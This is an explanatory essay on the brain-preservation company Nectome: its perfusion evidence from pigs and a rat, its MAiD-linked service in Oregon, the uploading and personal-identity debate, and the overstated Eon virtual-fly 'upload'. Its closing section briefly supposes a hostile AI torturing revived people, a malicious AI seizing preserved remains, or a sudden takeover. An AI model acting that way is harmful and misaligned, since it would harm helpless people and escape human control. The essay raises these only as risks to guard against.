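Her best human result came from a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS, who died with medical assistance and left his body to research. Song perfused it about 90 minutes after his death, much faster than cryonics teams usually manage. Some brain regions received no fluid. Even in a region that fluid reached, her electron microscope image shows swelling around a capillary and an indistinct tangle of nerve fibres. Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think the tissue was traceable. Song still calls the brain the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, and writes that the extent of the damage scares her. She says every other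 human brain she preserved after an appreciable delay was also untraceable, and she gave up on the hospice plan.

Song took her current time limit for starting perfusion from experiments on rats. She and Dever describe "textbook-quality" preservation when perfusion began within twelve minutes of death. After longer delays, stretches of blood vessel failed to fill. Song also began giving a blood thinner before death.

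Twelve minutes leaves little time for surgery on a large body. In 2021 Song and two assistants needed 22 minutes for a pig, according to *Nectome* (2026), Max Harms's account of his visit to the company. Harms is an AI alignment researcher who wants Nectome to succeed and has bought two of its discount cards. By the time of his visit the surgery took closer to five minutes, and Song's record was four and a half. Nectome now connects the pump to the arteries at the heart rather than to the carotid arteries, which look like a quicker route to the brain. A human brain also needs fluid through a second pair of arteries, and delicate work on the neck slows the surgeon down.

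### Three pigs and a rat

Song and two colleagues at Nectome, Anna LaVergne and Borys Wróbel, published the pig results as a bioRxiv preprint in March 2026. In the abstract, also in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, they report that light microscopy and 3D electron microscopy showed "connectomically traceable whole brains". They put the limit at about 14 minutes from cardiac arrest to the start of the blood washout.

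That limit comes from three pigs. As Kalfus and colleagues summarise the preprint, preservation succeeded in one pig after 13.8 minutes of ischemia and failed in two others, after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. If all pigs had the same limit, it would lie between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, so 14 is a cautious reading. But with only one pig at each delay, nobody can separate the effect of the delay from differences between the pigs. Song's twelve minutes is sensible for planning because it leaves some margin.

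In the same review, Kalfus and colleagues mention poor preservation in the white matter of pigs perfused after death, especially in the border zones between neighbouring arteries. White matter contains the long fibres that join distant parts of the brain, and tracing a synapse back to a distant cell means following one of these fibres. If the successful pig had such flaws, calling its whole brain traceable would overstate the result. Kalfus and colleagues also concluded, with high confidence, that nobody had yet replicated a protocol that reliably perfuses nearly all of nearly every brain after any given delay. Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, co-wrote the review.

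Song's other main evidence is a demonstration for Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was considering whether to support Nectome. At the company's laboratory in Vancouver, Washington, Critch watched Song give a rat a blood thinner and then simulate an assisted death. After the rat's heart stopped, she waited five minutes to represent the time needed for surgery on a larger body. Washing out the blood, fixing the brain and adding cryoprotectant took about nine hours. Song then cut the brain in half, stored one half at −32 °C and left the other in an oven at 60 °C for about twelve hours. By the halving rule for reaction speeds, that time in the oven is equivalent to about eight days at room temperature.

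The next day Critch used a random number generator to choose four slices from each half and sent them to an electron microscopy laboratory at Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged the brain traceable and the two halves nearly identical in quality. He recommended an investment of $550,000, which Nectome has received.

Because Critch chose the slices, Song could not have picked the best ones. The oven test also supports her claim that a preserved body can spend some time at room temperature. But the evidence comes from one rat, after a delay well within the limit. The two images Song chose to present are also flat sections, though she criticizes older cryonics images for being single frames, and the BPF judged her earlier brains from 3D volumes.

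### Slower deaths

The pigs were young and healthy, whereas Nectome's clients will be terminally ill, and many will be old, with diseased arteries. Harms adds that, as he understands it, the pigs did not die from the kind of medication that MAiD patients swallow, and that patients sometimes take hours to die. Their breathing slows during that time, so the brain may run short of oxygen before the twelve minutes begin. In Nectome's *Less Dead* (2026), the post that launched the service, Song makes her limit conditional on "a quick respiratory death".

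Harms gives a 45% chance that full perfusion will prove impossible in at least a quarter of cases, and a 75% chance that Nectome will lose significant parts of many early clients while it gains experience. When he asked Song about this, she did not seem to have a good answer, beyond accepting that her team will sometimes have to save what it can. His percentages are guesses, but no experiment yet contradicts them, and Harms is a supporter who would still choose Nectome over traditional cryonics.

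Song's answer to general doubts about quality is outside review. Nectome is seeking accreditation from the BPF, and she has asked Hayworth to take a large part in the process. Reviewers would need an electron microscope, because damage can be missed without one. In *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026) describe perfusing the brains of three human donors and a dog with a fixative that contained dehydrating agents. The results looked adequate or better to the eye and on medical scans, but electron microscopy revealed shrunken cell branches and distorted membranes. A reviewer who finds such damage in a client's brain can warn future clients, but the procedure cannot be repeated on that brain.

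Legal procedures can also cause the delay that a planned death is supposed to avoid. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a case report, describes a woman who died at home by assisted suicide. A doctor had to record a non-natural death, and the police and a prosecutor had to release her body. The autopsy took place 20 hours after she died, and the pathologists preserved her brain by soaking it in fixative. Wróbel spent almost three years looking into assisted dying in Europe before Nectome decided to concentrate on Oregon and Washington.

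### Whether untraceable means lost

Under the electron microscope, the woman's brain still showed synapses and vesicles, but the tissue around them was full of holes. Song assumes that a brain is untraceable until someone shows otherwise, and she does not accept an untraceable brain as a preserved person. Andrew McKenzie, who studies donated human brains at Apex Neuroscience in Salem, Oregon, thinks that the right standard is still an open question and that tissue nobody can trace with today's methods may still hold the information.

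His claim that there is no sharp cut-off is well supported. The review he wrote with Nectome's staff found no consistent time at which brains stop being perfusable. In one study it covered, of 77 human donors, fluid still reached parts of some brains six to eight days after death. But getting fixative to a region is much easier than preserving its wiring, as the experiment with dehydrating agents from McKenzie's own group shows.

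Song's theory also partly supports him. Her test requires only that different people's brains remain different after preservation, not that today's microscopists can trace the fibres. Tracing them is enough to show that the wiring survived, but it may also survive in swollen tissue where the fibres are too hard to follow. Broken membranes are a worse problem, because many different wirings could then end up in the same state. Nobody knows how much of the damage in the 90-minute brain is of each kind. Song's standard is therefore stricter than her theory requires, though a company charging for preservation has good reason to be strict.

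The question matters most to people who cannot plan their deaths. Sparks Brain Preservation, also in Salem, accepts people who have been dead for days and charges $36,000 to $59,000. When the blood vessels are too damaged, its staff open the skull and soak the brain in fixative. Song advised the company on its early cases. Sparks acknowledges on its website that it cannot yet reliably preserve synaptic connections throughout a whole human brain. Nectome refuses such late cases. If McKenzie is right, it may be turning away people it could have preserved. On Song's view, late preservation may keep too little of them. In a reply to Harms, a Sparks research scientist argued that no organisation has yet met the BPF's standards for preserving people.

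### The service Nectome offers

Jessica Radley returned to Nectome as chief executive in 2025. In March 2026, with Song as chief technology officer, the company began selling preservations for $250,000 each. Until the end of April, buyers could instead pay $100,000 for a preservation or $20,000 for a discount card. The card took 10% off the price immediately and another 9% for each year the holder waited, so it would cover the full price after ten years. Buyers can transfer either the preservation or the card to someone else.

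The client must have a prognosis of less than six months, get two doctors' agreement, and travel to Oregon, which allows MAiD for non-residents. Nectome wants clients to spend their last days with their families in a house with an operating room next to the living room. Its staff would preserve the whole body, and the family could then hold an open-casket funeral. Nectome has no emergency service, so the offer excludes people who die suddenly.

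Tying the sale to an arranged death also raises an ethical problem, because a patient who expects to be revived might choose to die sooner. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reports ethicists' concerns about consent and about whether a commercial service fits the intent of Oregon's law. Nectome plans to interview all clients to check that they understand the risks and can consent. The blood thinner raises a legal question, because doctors would have to prescribe it before death for a procedure that takes place afterwards. Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 and, as the medical information service Epocrates reports, described the law on interventions before death as ambiguous.

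After the funeral, the body would be stored at −32 °C, far warmer than the −135 °C of the prize-winning method. The cryoprotectant still prevents ice at this temperature, but the brain does not turn to glass, so it cannot crack the way contracting glass does. Ordinary industrial freezers can hold −32 °C without liquid nitrogen. The drawback is that chemical reactions run faster. By the halving rule, a century at −32 °C allows as much change as nearly three years at room temperature, while a century at −135 °C allows as much as 19 hours at room temperature.

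Song, LaVergne and Wróbel expect the brain's structure and large molecules to stay stable for thousands of years at their proposed storage temperature. Critch's oven test covered the equivalent of about a week at room temperature. Fixed brains keep their structure for decades in ordinary fluid storage, which makes centuries in the cold plausible, but lipids may be a weak point. Song writes that chemical links hold almost every lipid in place. But during Harms's visit, people said that aldehydes do not fix lipids and that lipid drift might be the first visible sign of ageing. This matters for the wiring because cell membranes consist largely of lipids.

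Storage for centuries also needs an organisation that lasts. Nectome intends to hand its clients to a separate nonprofit, with an endowment for each client of about 100 times the yearly cost of storage. In April 2026 the nonprofit did not exist. Harms estimated that Nectome was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year and had started 2026 with about $750,000. A group of investors had recently backed out.

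Song hoped that Nectome would gain accreditation and begin preserving people in 2026. In April it was still looking for a house near Portland, and its first commercial sale was the preservation of a dog. In May Hoodline reported that the company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months, if they agreed to donate their bodies for research. As of early December, no news outlet appears to have reported an accreditation or a first human client.

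## Uploading or biological revival: how Song's position developed, 2018 to 2026

Glutaraldehyde preserves a cell by bonding its proteins together, which stops it from functioning. Nobody today can undo those bonds and restart the cell, so warming a fixed brain and giving it blood would not revive it. The most discussed route to revival, scanning and emulation, would destroy the brain, because the tissue has to be shaved away as it is photographed under a microscope. Cryonics organisations that vitrify without fixatives, such as Alcor, hope instead to repair and restart the original cells. But their method leaves the tissue shrunken and hard to read, which led Song to look for another one.

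In 2018 she openly accepted this trade. Her company, Nectome, offered to "back up your mind", and in Fortune she asked people to imagine existing imaging technology running "a million times faster" (Donnelly 2018). By 2026 Nectome called itself agnostic about the method of revival, which could be uploading, biological repair or some other means. Its clients can restrict the method. For example, they can forbid destructive scanning, or allow it only after 100 years and if nothing else works, or only after 1,000 other people have tried it and liked the result.

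Song's expectations have changed less than Nectome's policy. Replying to readers of the launch post, she predicted "very impressive uploading results" within a decade. She thinks these results will show that fixation preserves the necessary information, and that between 0.1% and 1% of people will then seriously consider preservation. Clients can rule out uploading for themselves, but Nectome's hopes of growth still depend on progress in uploading.

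### Undoing fixation

One reader asked whether anyone had ever reversed fixation, even in a single cell. Borys Wróbel replied for Nectome that the reactions between aldehydes and proteins are reversible in principle, but that reviving a fixed cell or organ would probably take nanotechnology about as advanced as that needed to repair the damage from current cryonics. If he is right, fixation gives up very little, because biological revival is about equally remote with either method.

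That comparison is fair for cryonics as organisations usually practise it, after a delay and with severe dehydration, but less convincing against vitrification at its best. The 2026 mouse experiments that left two whole brains badly shrunken also restored function to rewarmed hippocampal tissue, which nobody has done with fixed tissue. A commenter put this result to Song, adding that the slices had regained synaptic plasticity, the ability of synapses to change strength, while whole brains recovered much less consistently.

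The slice experiments show that brain tissue can stop all activity, be vitrified and work again. But a thin slice absorbs cryoprotectant through its surfaces, while a human brain has to receive it through blood vessels and across the blood-brain barrier, where the shrinkage begins. Reversible cryopreservation is therefore a serious research programme, but no one can yet offer it to a dying patient.

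Alcor does not plan to use ASC. JohnGreer points to Alcor's 2018 statement on the pig prize, which explains why the technique would not help to revive tissue. This is consistent with Alcor's aim of reviving the original cells. Song is a former Alcor member and, according to the Foresight Institute, had not signed up for cryopreservation as of 2022. She still advises Alcor's members to keep their memberships in case they die suddenly. She has also said she wouldn't be very surprised if a brain frozen without any protection held enough molecular clues for someone to reconstruct it, but she objects that nobody can show that it does.

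Nectome's neutrality also fits its refusal to store brains alone. In her Long Now talk, Song argued that people with quadriplegia keep their memories and personality, which suggests that the brain is what matters. She still thinks a future scientist could probably rebuild a body from the brain's model of it, but she is not 95% confident, and she does not want to throw away something that turns out to matter. She was particularly worried about the spinal cord, which she had thought of as a bundle of cables until she looked at its grey matter and synapses. Rebuilding a body might also require the revived person's help, which could feel like years of physical therapy. Storing the rest of the body at −32 °C adds comparatively little to the cost.

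### Is the emulation the same person?

JohnGreer has a more basic objection to uploading. He writes that even a perfect emulation would not be him, for the same reason that he would refuse a teleporter that destroyed his body and built a copy elsewhere. When he later interviewed Song for more than three hours, this turned out to be their real disagreement. She would use the teleporter, since she cares about whether her memories survive and the algorithm that makes up her consciousness keeps running somewhere. He cares about who has the experience, and if someone pricked his copy's hand, the copy would feel it and he would not.

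Song defended her view in an interview with Thor Benson for Digital Trends, using the example of a robot that repeats every brushstroke of a famous painting. She argued that the dead artist in a sense still controls the new picture, because if the artist had painted a stroke differently, the robot would too. In the same way, every choice a person made has shaped the brain that a copy would have. Song grants that a copy assembled today did not literally live through those events, but she calls authenticity a "collective fiction" and asks whether valuing it does people any good.

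The example shows that a copy can continue a causal history, but it does not answer JohnGreer's objection, because a painting has no experiences to lose. An experiment could not settle whether he is right, since an emulation with Song's memories would report that she had survived either way. In the Long Now talk, Song tried to make such problems seem less deep by simulating a pendulum whose regular swing became chaotic once she added a small second pendulum. JohnGreer replied that this does not narrow the explanatory gap, the puzzle of why physical processes come with experience at all. Nectome will let clients who share his view forbid destructive scanning, but they must then wait for a technology that can undo fixation.

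A copy would be enough for another of Song's aims, preserving what people know. She calls herself an archivist, and told Digital Trends that uploading would begin an "era of living memory" and change society as profoundly as writing did. At the Long Now, she said the easiest way to recover what a preserved person knew would be to simulate their brain and ask them. JohnGreer thought it would be far cheaper to film people with a phone while they are alive. But a recording would contain only answers to questions that someone had thought to ask.

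Song also concedes that a brain alone does not hold all of a person's memories. Under the launch post, she describes a couple, married for 50 years, in which one always forgets a name in a particular story and the other always supplies it. She also remembers a glue from her childhood that nobody makes any more, and suspects its smell would bring back something important. She writes that, for some memories, preserving people without their community and surroundings would be like encrypting a hard drive and throwing away the key.

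This qualifies her claim that fixation involves no separate key for each person. Fixation adds none, but part of a key may already have formed outside the skull during the person's life. Her remedy is to preserve as many people as possible, so that they reach the future together. That could help the couple, provided both die in a way that allows preservation and can pay for it, but it would not bring back the glue.

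### From 70 years to five

Song's forecasts for reading a brain have become much shorter since she guessed 70 years at the Long Now. In her 2022 contest essay, she wrote that scanning a human brain at nanoscale resolution would be possible within ten years for around $1 trillion, and that the cost would keep falling exponentially. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities* (2023), a summary of her talk at a workshop on whole brain emulation, she discussed a human upload within five years. A scan that captured every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million.

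That is a ten-thousandth of the price she had given a year earlier, and the summary does not explain the difference. Some of the forecasts are for scanning a brain, which is only part of emulating it, but the range is still wide enough to suggest that her dates are guesses about how fast several technologies will improve. A client should not plan around any of them.

Her optimism in 2023 came from transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. She suggested they could learn the brain's structural language as they had learned human language. Researchers would start with simpler animals and build a "fully differentiable pipeline", in which a computer can work backwards from an error in the final output and adjust every earlier step to reduce it. Transformers with an unlimited context window, which can use any amount of earlier input, might then capture how a brain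 changes as it learns.

This kind of training could fill in quantities that a scan does not measure. But it rewards a model for producing the right output, even if the model does so differently from the brain. In 2026, there was a public argument about whether the brain or the training deserved the credit in the case of a fruit fly.

### The Eon fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that Song helped found and still advises, released videos of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then eats. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* quotes Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, calling the fly a "real uploaded animal". The Carboncopies Foundation writes that the claim drew millions of views and surprised neuroscientists.

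Eon Systems published the technical account a few days later, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections from the connectome of an adult fly. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals while the total slowly leaks away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Software had inferred from electron microscope images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Song had said this information was missing for the roundworm, but researchers could estimate it for the fly from structure alone.

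Eon connected this model to a virtual body with 87 joints, built by other researchers. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the model, and a few of the model's output neurons steer the body. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

Much of the behaviour came from outside the brain model, however. The leg movements for walking came from controllers trained to imitate real flies. A fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon used only a handful, including two types for steering and one for forward speed. The team set by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. Visual signals reached the brain model but had so little influence on behaviour that Eon calls them somewhat "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

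Song compares the arrangement to a person controlling a character in a video game. The brain model helped determine when the fly turned, stopped, groomed or ate, while the body model could already move the legs on its own. A commenter under Nectome's post pointed out that the walking controller works without any brain attached, so realistic walking isn't evidence for the brain model. Eon's publicity had suggested otherwise. Its announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, described several behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", and another commenter quoted the line "No hand-coded behaviors" from the company's front page.

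Ken Hayworth, who also advised Eon, objected publicly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him saying that Eon ignored his most important advice, which was not to declare a fly uploaded without "damn good evidence". Song replied that she respects few scientists more, but that he had been a little harsh and was judging a one-line social media post as if it were a scientific paper. She calls the fly a "partial upload" and "weak evidence" that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. She says she would have been slightly more inclined to think that subtle chemistry matters if such a simple model had produced nothing like animal behaviour.

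"Weak evidence" seems right. Shiu's model had already reproduced parts of feeding and grooming from the wiring before Eon gave it a body. "Partial upload" is harder to defend, because no one had tried to carry over the fly's own memories. Eon itself warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Song also has an interest in how the result is interpreted, as an adviser to Eon and a seller of preservation.

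Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how little a lifelike animation can prove. They connected the 302-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly, randomly assigning signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched those of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though a worm's nervous system does not control legs. The researchers call the model biologically meaningless and say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

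According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Brunton posted the work in response to Eon. Eon chose neurons that experiments had already linked to turning, walking or feeding, so the work does not show that Eon's fly is equally meaningless. It gives more reason to worry about Song's 2023 proposal, because a pipeline that can adjust every step until the behaviour looks right could hide that the scan had missed something essential.

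### What would be persuasive

One of the commenters who criticised Eon described a test in which researchers would teach a living fly one of the most sophisticated behaviours a fly can learn, scan the fly, and see whether the emulation behaves the same way without being tuned to do so. The same result in *C. elegans* would impress this commenter somewhat less, but more than Eon's fly did.

This would test much more of Song's argument than the Eon fly did. If the researchers fixed the brain before scanning it, success would show that a particular memory had survived fixation and that a computer could use it. The Brain Preservation Foundation's grand prize requires someone to decode a memory by eye, but this test would not. An emulation could pass and still be unable to learn anything new, and another commenter expects learning to be the hard part. A person emulated that way might remember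 their life but form no lasting memories of anything that happened afterwards.

Emulating a mammal is much further off. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than that, and a human brain is a few thousand times larger than a mouse's. Eon nevertheless said in March 2026 that it wanted to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median date of around 2065 for this. They answered before the fly appeared, and better AI may shorten the work, but Eon's schedule leaves almost no time to discover which details of a mammal's synapses matter.

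Brain emulation is attracting more money and talent. Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025) describes Memazing, a start-up from the prize judge Sebastian Seung. He wants to build digital brains from maps of animal brains and use what he learns to create a new kind of machine intelligence.

### AI and the risk of a bad revival

That second aim worries some people who study AI risk. Researchers would probably understand parts of the brain long before they could emulate a whole person. AI developers could use those parts to build more powerful systems without the human values that a complete emulation would have. On this view, research into emulation makes AI more dangerous until it fully succeeds. The objection applies to Eon and Memazing much more than to Nectome, since preserving a brain doesn't show researchers how to copy its abilities. But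 Nectome is counting on that research to win customers and, unless biological repair becomes possible first, to revive them.

Song's recorded remarks on AI are mostly about what it could do for emulation, but she said at the Long Now that it is dangerous for technology to grow ever more powerful while people are born no wiser. She also thinks that AI systems, including today's, deserve to be preserved and brought into the future, as people do. This view appears in *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, a 2026 essay. Nectome hired its writer, who works mainly at an organisation founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the risk of extinction from AI.

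The essay addresses why anyone should be preserved if AI may transform the world within a few years, a question Nectome had promised to take up. If AI goes well, preservation could save people who would otherwise die just before the cures arrive, so it matters most for the old and the ill. If AI kills everyone, the preserved die too. If progress slows, the ordinary case for preservation stands. In a more chaotic future, fixed bodies would survive power cuts and could even be stored in Arctic permafrost. The writer adds that people whose only other hope of escaping death is superintelligence might feel less need to rush towards it. This is plausible for a few individuals, but preservation would have to become far more common and trusted to change the pace of AI development.

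The essay gives less attention to the possibility that someone would revive preserved people to harm them. One commenter on the launch post asked whether even a 2% chance of being tortured for a billion years by a hostile AI or government should make death preferable. Another thought revival was at least as likely to go badly as to go well, given where the world is heading.

Nectome offers conditional cremation as a protection. Before preservation, clients choose whether to be cremated if the company is about to lose custody of their bodies, for instance because of a major change of government, or to stay preserved even if Nectome can no longer control what happens next. The essay says clients can also set personal thresholds for other events, such as a malicious AI trying to obtain their remains.

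This is a sensible choice to offer, but it depends on the staff recognising the danger in time and still being free to act. They might have no chance to do so in a sudden takeover, and if they acted on a false alarm, they would destroy someone who could have had a good life. Cremation also protects only people who have not been scanned, because someone can copy an existing scan.
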